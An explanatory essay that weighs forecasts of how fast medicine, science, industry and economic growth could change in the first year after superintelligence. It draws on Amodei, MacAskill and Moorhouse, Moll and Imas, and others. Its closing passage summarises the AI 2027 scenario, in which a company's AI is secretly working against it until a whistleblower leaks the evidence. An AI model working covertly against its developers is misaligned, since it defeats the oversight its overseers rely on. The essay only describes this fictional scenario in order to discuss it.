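Amodei still expected biology to advance much faster. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. These discoveries are often new tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concluded that millions of AI researchers, each smarter than a Nobel laureate, could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biology into five to ten. He was "very skeptical" about fitting 100 years into one, because too many things would have to work the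 first time.

CRISPR is a good example of an overlooked idea, but we remember it because it worked. Nobody keeps a list of the equally clever ideas that would have failed in the laboratory.

### A drug designed on the first day

Suppose a superintelligence designs a promising drug on the day people agree that it exists. In the United States the drug would normally go through these steps. The times for trials and review are the ones that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, gives as typical:

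| Step | Typical time now | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, then tests on cells and animals | 3 to 6 years | Most of the discovery, some of the testing |
| Phase 1: safety, in 20 to 100 people | Several months | Choosing the dose |
| Phase 2: signs that it works, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Recruitment, and the number of patients |
| Phase 3: proof, in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | The same, if the drug works very well |
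| Review by the regulator | 6 to 10 months | Most of the reading and checking |

Planning, recruitment and gaps between the phases add more time. OpenAI says clinical trials alone take nearly 7.5 years on average, and NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer’s To Be Cured In 10 Years?* gives 10 to 12 years for the whole process.

The COVID-19 vaccines show how fast medicine can move. Moderna settled on a design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The first volunteer got an injection in March, a trial with 30,000 people began in July, and the FDA authorised the vaccine in December. A superintelligence that designed the vaccine in one second would have shortened those eleven months by a few days.

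Those months were also unusually favourable. Scientists had worked on similar vaccines for years, governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether they worked, and the virus spread so fast that the trials soon had enough infections to compare. Alzheimer's disease develops much more slowly. Amodei still thinks a drug that works really well could go from start to finish in about a year, and that regulators could arguably have approved the vaccines in two months.

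He argues that much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. If a trial of a typical drug needs 1,600 patients, a trial of one with four times the effect needs only 100, whom doctors can recruit much faster.

However, the waiting time doesn't shrink in the same way. Nobody can find out in six months whether a treatment keeps people alive for five years. Small trials also miss rare dangers. If 100 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 patients without a reaction.

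Better predictions could replace some of this work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that AI could predict whether a drug is toxic, which would avoid tests on several animal species. It could also pick doses more accurately and use existing data to replace some of the untreated patients in a trial. Regulators would first need evidence that such predictions are reliable, which would come mostly from comparing the predictions with real trials.

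After twelve months, if everyone hurried and nothing went wrong, the drug might have passed phase 1 and be partway through phase 2, with perhaps a hundred people having taken it. In an emergency, or for a quickly fatal disease that the drug obviously cured, some patients might get it earlier. Pharmacies almost certainly wouldn't stock it. Nearly every new medicine regulators approved that year would be one people had discovered long before.

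Thousands of such drugs could be in development instead of one, and more of them might work. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials now gets approved. If AI raised that to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines, but most would still take years to arrive.

Patients could benefit sooner from drugs that already exist. A superintelligence could search old trial data and medical records for signs that a cheap, familiar drug also works against another disease. American doctors are allowed to prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses, so such a discovery could reach patients within weeks, though nobody knows how many there are to find.

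### Has Amodei revised his forecast?

Amodei hasn't lengthened the timeline in his 2024 forecast. In July 2026 he told the medical news site STAT that AI wasn't yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that he blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around science. The lack of such progress so far doesn't refute his forecast, which starts only when sufficiently powerful AI exists.

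CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* quotes an August post in which he wrote that it would be possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years. By November he was telling investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*.

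That claim is stronger than the original. In the original essay, some rare cancers would persist, and the timeline started with the arrival of powerful AI, while the investor video seems to count from now. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's own figures. He says in his policy essay that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and that AI will jam the system unless governments reform it. At that speed, a cure would have to enter the pipeline by about 2029 to come out before the end of 2036, and it would then still have to reach patients.

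Two drug company heads were unconvinced. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, Kalinic quotes Dave Ricks of Eli Lilly, who called randomised human proof "the long pole in the tent", meaning the part that takes longest. Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals called the timelines "complete BS". He said Vertex had tried about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug by itself.

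Leiden's experience is with AI that fell far short of superintelligence, so it is weak evidence about the year after superintelligence. Ricks's objection is much more relevant, because human bodies would respond to drugs no faster than before. Amodei was selling shares when he made his boldest claim. Ricks's company, Lilly, is not hostile to AI, since its employees use Claude.

### More ideas than anyone can test

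An AI can suggest an experiment in seconds, but IBTimes UK points out that scientists still have to run it, measure the result and try to reproduce it. AI could therefore leave laboratories with more ideas than they can test.

The queue of untested ideas could grow even if AI also saved the scientists time. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and tests all ten. AI then doubles the number of ideas to 20 and frees enough time for 12 tests. The laboratory runs 20% more tests, but its backlog grows by eight ideas a month. AI may also help choose the best 12 of the 20, so the backlog needn't be a bad thing, but results wouldn't increase in proportion to the number of ideas.

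At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said natural science is harder to automate than coding or mathematics, partly because its output is harder to verify. According to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), he explained that checking a new compound or a prediction about physics may require an experiment. He also thought AI still lacked the ability to come up with the right question. A superintelligence would have that ability by definition, but it would still need the experiment. Even Altman, who talked in December 2026 about fitting a century or more of science into a year, was unsure how far that speedup would apply to physical experiments.

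Running many experiments at once can speed up research. Suppose a chemist is looking for the best of 1,000 recipes and each test takes a week. The search could take 19 years with one bench, but ten weeks with 100. But a project that needs five three-month experiments, each depending on the last, takes fifteen months however many benches there are. A superintelligence would help most here by needing fewer rounds, perhaps two instead of five, which would shorten the project to six months.

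Robots directed by AI could run laboratory experiments day and night, but the equipment for this is still fairly limited. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found that laboratory automation was advancing but hadn't yet had transformative effects. A superintelligence could use the existing automated laboratories on its first day, but somebody would have to build more.

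Biologists hope to build a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace experiments on living cells. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* points out that biologists often can't yet predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein when they put it into a bacterium. A good virtual cell would need much more data from real cells, so laboratories would probably get busier before simulation could save a lot of time.

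A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, asks how anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. That's a fair challenge to anyone who claims they are permanent, but it is weaker over a single year, because even a new method that works takes time to build and test.

### A century in a decade

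In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse make the most detailed case that such delays wouldn't prevent a huge acceleration. They argue that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To show how strange that would be, they imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The first Moon landing comes in mid-1929, and the Manhattan Project takes three months from its launch to Hiroshima.

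Their argument uses the growth model described earlier, in which researchers duplicate some of each other's work and ideas get harder to find. With λ at 0.75, making progress ten times as fast takes about 21 times as much research effort, because 21 to the power of 0.75 is roughly ten. Ideas would then get harder to find ten times as fast, so research effort would have to grow by 40% a year instead of the present 4% to keep up that pace. Combined with the initial 21-fold increase, a decade of that growth would bring research effort to about 600 times its starting level.

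MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more than that. Once AI has caught up with human researchers, research effort grows fivefold a year in their cautious scenario and 25-fold in their aggressive one. The 21-fold increase would take nearly two years from the agreed date in the cautious scenario and just under one in the aggressive scenario. They also allow for a lag of a few years before more research turns into more technology, so the decade in which they expect a century of progress could begin with an unremarkable year.

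They accept that experiments and equipment would slow things down. They calculate that with a fixed amount of equipment, a tenfold speedup would need nearly four times as much thinking as it otherwise would, or about 80 times today's amount. AI could supply that fairly soon. But the calculation assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. If thinking is instead a poor substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5, and makes up 70% of research, as in their model, then even unlimited thinking would make progress only about two and a half times as fast until more laboratories were built. How well thinking can replace equipment matters more than whether AI effort grows fivefold or 25-fold.

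MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could reanalyse old data and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most informative experiments. People whose office jobs AI had taken over could help run them. They also expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to advance much faster than particle physics and drug development, and point out that the average pace isn't limited to that of the slowest field.

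The average speedup across fields can be misleading. If half of all fields moved 20 times as fast and the other half didn't speed up, progress would be more than ten times as fast on average, but patients wouldn't notice the speedup if medicine were in the slow half.

### Robots that build robots

Factories could in principle grow in the same self-reinforcing way as AI research. In an industrial explosion, AI-controlled robots would mine materials and build factories and more robots, so production would no longer depend on how many people are available to work.

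In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast physical output could grow. He used American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He found that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Today's economy can't do this, largely because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. If people consumed half the output instead of reinvesting nearly all of it, output would still double every 20 months.

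MacAskill and Moorhouse get a similar range from simpler examples. If automated factories can build copies of themselves in two years and spend three-quarters of their capacity doing so, their number doubles about every two and a half years. Robots might multiply faster, since one that costs $100,000 and works around the clock could do $250,000 worth of manual work a year, enough to pay for a second robot within six months. They also cite fruit fly populations, which can double their total weight in under a week, as a hint of how fast very advanced machines might multiply.

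But even a rapid doubling produces little at first if there are few robots to begin with. Suppose there are 100,000 capable robots on the agreed date, and that only robots build robots:

| Doubling time | Robots after one year | Robots after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 132,000 | 400,000 |
| 1 year | 200,000 | 3.2 million |
| 6 months | 400,000 | 102 million |

Even in the last row, the world has roughly one robot for every 9,000 workers at the end of the first year. To become common within twelve months, robots would have to double in number nearly every month, reaching about 400 million.

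People in existing factories would build the first large batches of robots. Binder expects robot production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Industry would first need many more machine tools, chips and power stations. He estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, and overall production several years. During the early boom, investors would bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, so the first effects ordinary people noticed might be higher prices for physical goods and more factory jobs.

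Human workers could also produce more before the robots were ready. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) describe a first stage in which AI directs human labour. They guess that workers might become about twice as productive, better management might triple output, and the number of manual workers might double, which together would raise physical output roughly tenfold. They are very unsure of these figures. Retraining that many people and finding machines for them to use would probably take more than a year.

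Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later than the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies straight away, but making millions of robots takes years, even with a perfected design. New power stations and high-tech factories usually take one to three years to build. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months, which MacAskill and Moorhouse treat as the extreme case. If work on a robot factory began on the agreed date and went equally fast, the factory would have two months left in the year to make robots.

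## Would economic growth jump within the year?

Most growth in the first twelve months would have to come from AI used in existing offices, shops and factories, because a robot factory that opens ten months into the year adds very little to that year's output. Some people in the AI industry expect growth rates that the United States has seen only in wartime, while most economists expect something much closer to the usual 2% a year.

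### From 4% a year to 100%

Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner had written in 2024 that the coming decade could bring 30% a year or more. In August 2026 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote all three and call 4 to 5% a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They take Douglas to mean 100% a year, though a doubling could also take longer than that. Here is what each rate would do to an economy with an output of 100:

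| Forecast | Growth a year | Output after one year | Output after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual American growth | 2% | 102 | 135 |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | 104–105 | 180–208 |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 110–115 | 418–814 |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 130 | 5,100 |
| Douglas, if output doubles every year | 100% | 200 | 3.3 million |

Moll and Imas suggest starting with the last column. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in 15 years is forecasting growth of only 4.7% a year. For people to be ten times as rich by then, growth would have to be 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make them a hundred times as rich as today.

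This is a good check on forecasts for whole decades, but it is less useful for a single year. One year of 15% growth only takes output from 100 to 115, which is not an absurd level. American output grew by more than 15% a year from 1941 to 1943, though much of that growth came from people who had been out of work and from a government willing to buy almost any number of ships and aircraft.

Elon Musk has lowered his near-term forecast for economic growth. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* cites his earlier prediction of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months. In September 2026 he guessed that AI would roughly double American growth to 4% the following year, "maybe even more", according to The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*.

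### The road to $44 trillion

The most detailed of the high scenarios comes from Anthropic. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, worked out three paths for the American economy, without saying how likely each one is. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, gives the results in dollars, starting from a GDP of about $31 trillion in January 2026:

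| Scenario | GDP in January 2030 | Growth over the previous year | Share of all tasks AI has affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $33.6 trillion | 2.0% | – |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 2.4% | 4% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 5.4% | 12% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 15.4% | 30% |

Even in the extreme scenario, growth averages only about 9% a year over the four years, because almost all the divergence comes after 2027.

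The AI in that scenario isn't superintelligent. It slightly more than doubles productivity on the tasks it affects, and robots don't improve quickly. But the scenario requires people to adopt AI very fast. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14% of the economy's tasks, and that people used it for roughly a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all tasks. In the scenario, that share rises to 30% in three and a half years. If the rise took one year instead, output could grow by about a third in that year, provided companies could build the extra equipment just as quickly, which they almost certainly couldn't.

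Discussing the scenarios in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said he expects AI to become "really, really good" but to spread through the economy more slowly than people think. He said this a month before he announced the singularity in October. The two statements are consistent because the October announcement was about research, while his NPR comments were about the whole economy.

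### When capital brings its own labour

Economic theory does not rule out explosive growth. In the standard textbook model, an economy produces output using labour and capital, which includes machines, buildings and software. If the number of workers stays the same, each addition of capital helps less than the last. For example, a tenth excavator is little use to a crew of five. If capital earns 40% of income, roughly its share in the United States, doubling the amount of capital raises output by only 32%.

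Now suppose that machines can do everything the workers do. Every new machine then comes with its own operator, so to speak, and doubling the capital doubles output. Growth no longer slows down as capital accumulates. In the simplest version of the model it settles at

growth = (share of output invested) × (yearly output per dollar of capital) − (share of capital that wears out each year)

If people invest 20% of output, a dollar of capital produces 33 cents a year, and 5% of capital wears out annually, then the economy grows at an unremarkable 1.6% a year. If they invest 40% and each dollar of capital produces 67 cents, it grows at nearly 22%. Replacing workers with machines therefore lets growth continue without more people, but explosive growth also requires much more investment or much more productive machines.

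Growth may jump without full automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in Epoch's own model, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated just 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating between 50 and 70% of them. The result depends heavily on how easily the economy can substitute automated tasks for the others.

### Five assumptions

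Moll and Imas accept all this as theory. They are also "extremely bullish on AI" and think that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, so they can't be accused of underrating the technology. They think double-digit growth is still extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years because it requires five assumptions to hold at once:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
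2. People keep spending a lot on the things AI produces.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest in order to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

Fast automation is the hardest to achieve in twelve months. Many jobs mix different kinds of tasks, and an AI that can do most of the tasks still leaves somebody to do the rest. Moll and Imas therefore reject Dwarkesh Patel's comparison of AI to a million new workers. A new worker can do the whole mix, such as carrying a box upstairs and dealing with an angry customer, and also spends wages in local shops.

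The assumption about spending is less obvious. As AI makes something cheaper, people may spend less on it in total, so its further growth matters less to the economy. Suppose AI-made goods account for 10% of spending, and then their output rises tenfold while their price falls to a twentieth. People now spend half as much on them, so the fastest-growing part of the economy has shrunk to about 5% of spending. The money goes to whatever AI can't supply, such as land in a good location. It may also go to services that people value partly because a particular human provides them, which *What will be scarce?* calls the relational sector.

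The investor Cathie Wood argued that the number of tokens AI models process had grown 25-fold in a year and would probably push American economic growth into double digits. But the price per token had fallen by more than 90%, according to 虎嗅网's *木头姐预言AI推理Token用量增长25倍或使美国GDP达两位数增长* (2026). At a tenth of the price, 25 times as many tokens cost 2.5 times as much. Her firm's model has productivity growing by 5 to 7% and the workforce by about 1%, which adds up to growth of 6 to 8%, short of double digits.

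Robin Hanson argues in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* that a country couldn't get rich by training everyone in mathematics and selling mathematical advice to the world, because there is little demand for it. He is writing about AI that excels mainly at mathematics and coding, so most of this objection wouldn't apply to a superintelligence, though it would still have to sell things people want.

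Demand needn't fall short just because AI takes people's jobs and wages lag behind. The owners of capital could spend their gains on more machines, and GDP includes machines as well as groceries. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, those owners receive nearly the whole gain from AI, while workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without it. The writer Martin Ford has argued instead that an economy of mass production must decline once automation goes far enough, because workers and customers are the same people. Demand could also fall short if the owners didn't spend their gains, as might happen in a recession or a panic.

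Cyberattacks alone would have to be catastrophic to cancel out a jump in growth. Shutting down the entire economy for a day would reduce a year's output by about 0.27%, so cancelling 10% growth would take a shutdown of more than five weeks. Smaller attacks could still hurt growth by making companies afraid to connect AI to anything important.

Moll and Imas overstate their case when they say all five assumptions must hold. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% even though automated research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise have been. Korinek and colleagues say their model probably understates this effect. Automating existing work could therefore produce double-digit growth for a year or two, even if discoveries took much longer to reach the economy.

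### A bet at four to one

Moll has put money on his view. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he stakes $40,000 against $10,000 from Will MacAskill, and three other people bet larger sums on the same terms. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The peak must be at least a year old. A recovery from a slump doesn't count. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 and then bounced back to 104 within a year, it would have grown by almost 16% but would be only 4% above its old peak. (The population includes only humans, even if official statistics one day count AI systems as people.)

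At these odds, each side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. The bet therefore shows that Moll thinks the chance is below 20%, which is a weaker claim than "extremely unlikely". The bet also covers only seven more years. Under Anthropic's extreme scenario, MacAskill would probably win narrowly at the start of 2030.

### Weak links

A hospital that gets instant, free and perfect diagnoses still needs nurses, beds and surgeons, so it may treat somewhat more patients but not a hundred times as many. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call tasks like nursing and surgery weak links, because the slowest of them limits the output of the whole economy.

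Suppose that tasks making up 30% of costs become free, and that no task can substitute for another. Something that cost $100 to make now costs $70, so the same people and machines can make 100/70, or 1.43 times as much. That is the most the economy can gain, however brilliantly AI does those tasks. If some substitution is possible, the limit becomes

output = (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times the old level

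where s is the share of costs that becomes free and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The formula assumes that the people and machines that used to do the free tasks have all moved to the remaining ones. If they haven't moved yet, output is 30% lower than the formula gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | Before anyone changes task | After people and machines have moved |
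|---|---|---|
| 0 | ×1 | ×1.43 |
| 0.5 | ×1.43 | ×2.04 |
| 0.8 | ×4.2 | ×5.9 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, but estimates range from below one to above one, so we can't tell from the data whether there is a limit at all.

The middle column is more relevant to the first year, because an accountant whose work AI now does for free can't become a nurse or an electrician in a few months. Korinek and colleagues found that among unemployed Americans from office, sales, professional and management jobs who found new work, only 19% moved into other kinds of work. In the top row, where tasks can't substitute for each other, AI could take on 30% of the economy's work without raising output at all until the displaced workers found other work.

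Weak links limit how far output can rise, but they don't determine how fast it gets there. A gain of 43% spread over ten years adds about 3.6% a year to growth. The same gain in a single year would be the fastest growth in American history. The argument that weak links must keep growth slow therefore also depends on slow automation or slow movement between jobs.

*From AI boom to economic bust* (Korea Times, 2026) argues that even if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, total output would rise by "only 20 percent", because those industries make up about 20% of the economy. That figure is probably too high, since it assumes that people would want twice as much law and banking. If people wanted the same mix of goods as before, the gain would be about 11%. But either gain would be extraordinary within a single year.

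Jones and Tonetti expect a jump in growth to take much longer. They studied how American industries automated and found that most of the benefit came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. If no further tasks had moved to machines after 1950, productivity would have barely grown since. In their projection of this process, growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060.

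Jones and Tonetti stress that these numbers are very preliminary. They used ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry machines had already taken over, and they joke that this is the weak link in their results. Jones also co-wrote Anthropic's scenarios, one of which has the economy growing by 15% in 2030. Both papers treat tasks as weak links. They differ mainly in how quickly AI takes over tasks, and past rates of automation would be a poor guide to that pace once superintelligence existed.

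Critics of Jones's paper argue that bottlenecks may limit growth less than it predicts. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that Jones's fastest case reaches 13% growth by 2040, but predicts at least 30% on the grounds that AI will automate tasks sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* points out that in the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at their bottlenecks. If nurses became the bottleneck, their wages would rise and investors would put large sums into machines that do nursing. An episode of Epoch After Hours with the economist Phil Trammell adds that a newly noticed bottleneck may have been holding the economy back all along, in which case AI might relieve it and raise growth by more than the models predict.

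These replies are good over a decade or two but weaker over twelve months, because somebody would first have to design, test and build the nursing machine.

### Why the two camps stay apart

Many low growth forecasts are about AI much weaker than superintelligence. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.7. Both papers use the same formula, and MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* attributes the difference to the numbers they put into it. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that forecasts vary so much largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't.

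If that were the whole explanation, the disagreement would end once everyone accepted that superintelligence existed. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that it wouldn't, since the two groups stay far apart even with an incentive to find common ground, perhaps because they start from different beliefs about how the world changes. This explanation fits Moll and Imas better, since they grant almost all the technologists' claims about capabilities and still arrive at 4 to 5%.

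### The electric factory

Economists who expect slow adoption often point to electricity. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but as Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee, the large gains in factories came only after 1914–17. Factories had been built around one big engine that drove all the machinery through belts, and replacing that engine with an electric motor helped only a little. The large gains came when manufacturers redesigned the whole factory for electric power and could arrange machines to suit the work, without having to keep them within reach of the belts.

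This slow history is compatible with Noah Smith's point that productivity in a line of work jumps once a technology is worth adopting there. Each industry may change quickly when it adopts the technology, while the whole economy changes slowly because industries adopt it at different times. Suppose an economy has 20 industries of equal size, and each doubles its output in the year it adopts AI. Total output grows by 5% in the first year if one industry adopts each year, but doubles if all 20 adopt in the same year.

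The best argument for a sudden jump is that a superintelligence could push many industries past the threshold at once. It would also run on computers that companies already own, so they would not have to wire their buildings first. It could work out a new layout for a factory or office in a day, whereas manufacturers needed decades of trial and error. However, companies would still have to move the machines, retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and wait for old contracts to end.

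Measured output may even fall at first. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity dips before it rises. If a firm takes ten of its 100 employees off their normal work to reorganise the business around AI, it sells less that year. The reorganisation is a valuable investment, but most of it doesn't appear in GDP because nobody buys it.

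A jump could also be temporary. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb with inventions that keep raising growth. Light bulbs made people more productive, but growth returned to normal once everyone had them. A first year of 10% growth could be similarly temporary, and only later years would show whether it was.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP adds up what people and governments pay for, so it is bad at measuring things that become free. A family that gets medical advice from a free AI service instead of paying $200 for an appointment is better off. But if the family spends the $200 on something else, GDP stays the same and does not include the advice.

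Economists have misjudged new technology for similar reasons before. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. Researchers have since estimated that households gain a lot from online shopping and good home internet access. These estimates try to measure what people would be willing to pay, which can be far more than they do pay.

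A cure could have the same effect. A cheap pill that replaced years of expensive treatment would be one of the best things to happen that year, but it would reduce spending on health care. The patients might go back to work and raise GDP later, but that is unlikely within the first twelve months.

### Where growth stood in 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of only 1.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 虎嗅网. By then, AI had affected the economy mostly through the money companies spent on it.

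Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the AI boom's effect on GDP. By the third quarter, companies' spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. This had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because roughly three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports. Including the rise in share prices, which makes people feel richer and spend more, brings the total to 0.6%. Furman also sees the beginnings of higher productivity "if you squint", but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of his simulation.

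Capital Economics estimates that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025 and will add roughly the same in 2026 (CBS News, *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*). The two-year total is twice Furman's figure for the buildout alone, but still small.

Federal Reserve staff reached a similar view of productivity in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They found that AI's effects on productivity and jobs appeared small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably had causes that predated the spread of generative AI. Adoption was growing quickly, but most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They did most of their analysis in June, before the strongest models of 2026 came out.

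Furman's simulations also suggest how another investment boom would affect GDP. If spending on data centres levels off at the rate he expects for the end of 2026, GDP will be about 0.45% higher at the end of 2028 than it would have been without the boom. If the spending keeps growing by half a percent of GDP every year, the gain is 0.7%. If the boom ends and the gains in AI shares disappear, growth falls by about half a percentage point in the following year. So even if investors responded to superintelligence by ordering far more chips, most of the immediate boost would go to the countries that make them.

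The boom may also be taking money from things that AI would later need. Furman reports that spending on factory construction fell by 22% in a year, after adjusting for costs. He argues that because the economy is already near full employment, extra demand from AI pushes up interest rates, which makes other investment more expensive.

None of these simulations includes a superintelligence. In June 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published an illustrative chart of American living standards that did. One line stayed close to the historical trend, with a small boost from AI. Another rose steeply after a benign singularity, and a third fell to zero because machines had wiped out humanity. The bank's economists saw little evidence for putting much weight on either extreme. The two steep lines illustrate scenarios that people debate and don't come from an economic model.

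### Reading the figures twelve months later

Suppose people agree on 1 January that superintelligence exists. A year later, the latest official figures for American GDP would cover July to September, so they would not include a surge that began in October. The first estimate for October to December would come out about a month after the anniversary, and statisticians would then revise it twice within a couple of months.

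The headline number can also overstate growth. American statisticians report quarterly growth as an annual rate, so a one-off rise of 1% in a quarter appears as growth of about 4%. Comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier avoids this, but the July-to-September figure would then include the last few months before the agreement as well as the first nine months after it.

If that comparison showed growth of 10%, later revisions to the data would be too small to matter. Growth that fast would show that the economy can respond within a year, unless the country had just come out of a deep recession. Economists would still want to know how many hours people had worked and what the extra output consisted of. If hours stayed flat, AI was probably making work far more productive. If much of the extra output was new data centres and power stations, the country might only be having a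 construction boom.

Growth of 3 or 4% would be much harder to interpret. It would fit Musk's guess for an ordinary year of AI progress and come close to the baseline of Moll and Imas, but a rising stock market, a tax cut or a good year for exports could produce it too. If growth were 2%, people could be fairly sure that the economy hadn't yet both automated a large part of its paid work with AI and moved the displaced workers into other jobs. But they couldn't conclude that AI had stopped improving, or that growth would stay at 2% the next year.

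## How do detailed forecasts describe the year, and could it be slowed deliberately?

A growth rate doesn't show who would be using the AI, or whether people would still be in charge of it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) addresses such questions by describing the arrival of superintelligence month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who heads a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten rewrote the text to make it a better story. It came out in April 2025, so there has been time for some of its predictions to prove wrong.

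The story follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research:

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Helps programmers | ×1.5 |
| January 2027 | Nearly matches the best research engineers | ×3 |
| March 2027 | Programs better than any human | ×4 |
| June 2027 | Does most of the research | ×10 |
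| September 2027 | Better than any human at AI research | ×50 |
| December 2027 | Much better than the best human at every mental task | – |

The last column compares OpenBrain's pace with its pace without AI. It covers only algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress in the story. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so when algorithms improve ten times as fast as normal, AI as a whole improves only about five times as fast.

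Kokotajlo and his co-authors allow for bottlenecks. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast. That multiple rises to fifty over the next six months, when the AI acquires "research taste", the judgement to choose which experiments are worth running. This is probably the boldest assumption in the story. Taste is hard to train because it takes a long time to find out whether a choice was good. OpenBrain gets round this by having its automated programmers build large numbers of practice projects. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* adds that smarter researchers would also get more out of the same chips.

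AI 2027 puts nine months between a superhuman programmer and superintelligence, but says progress could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower. The gap could then be less than two months or nearly four years.

### One vote, two endings

In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks evidence that OpenBrain's AI is working against the company. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story has a different ending for each decision.

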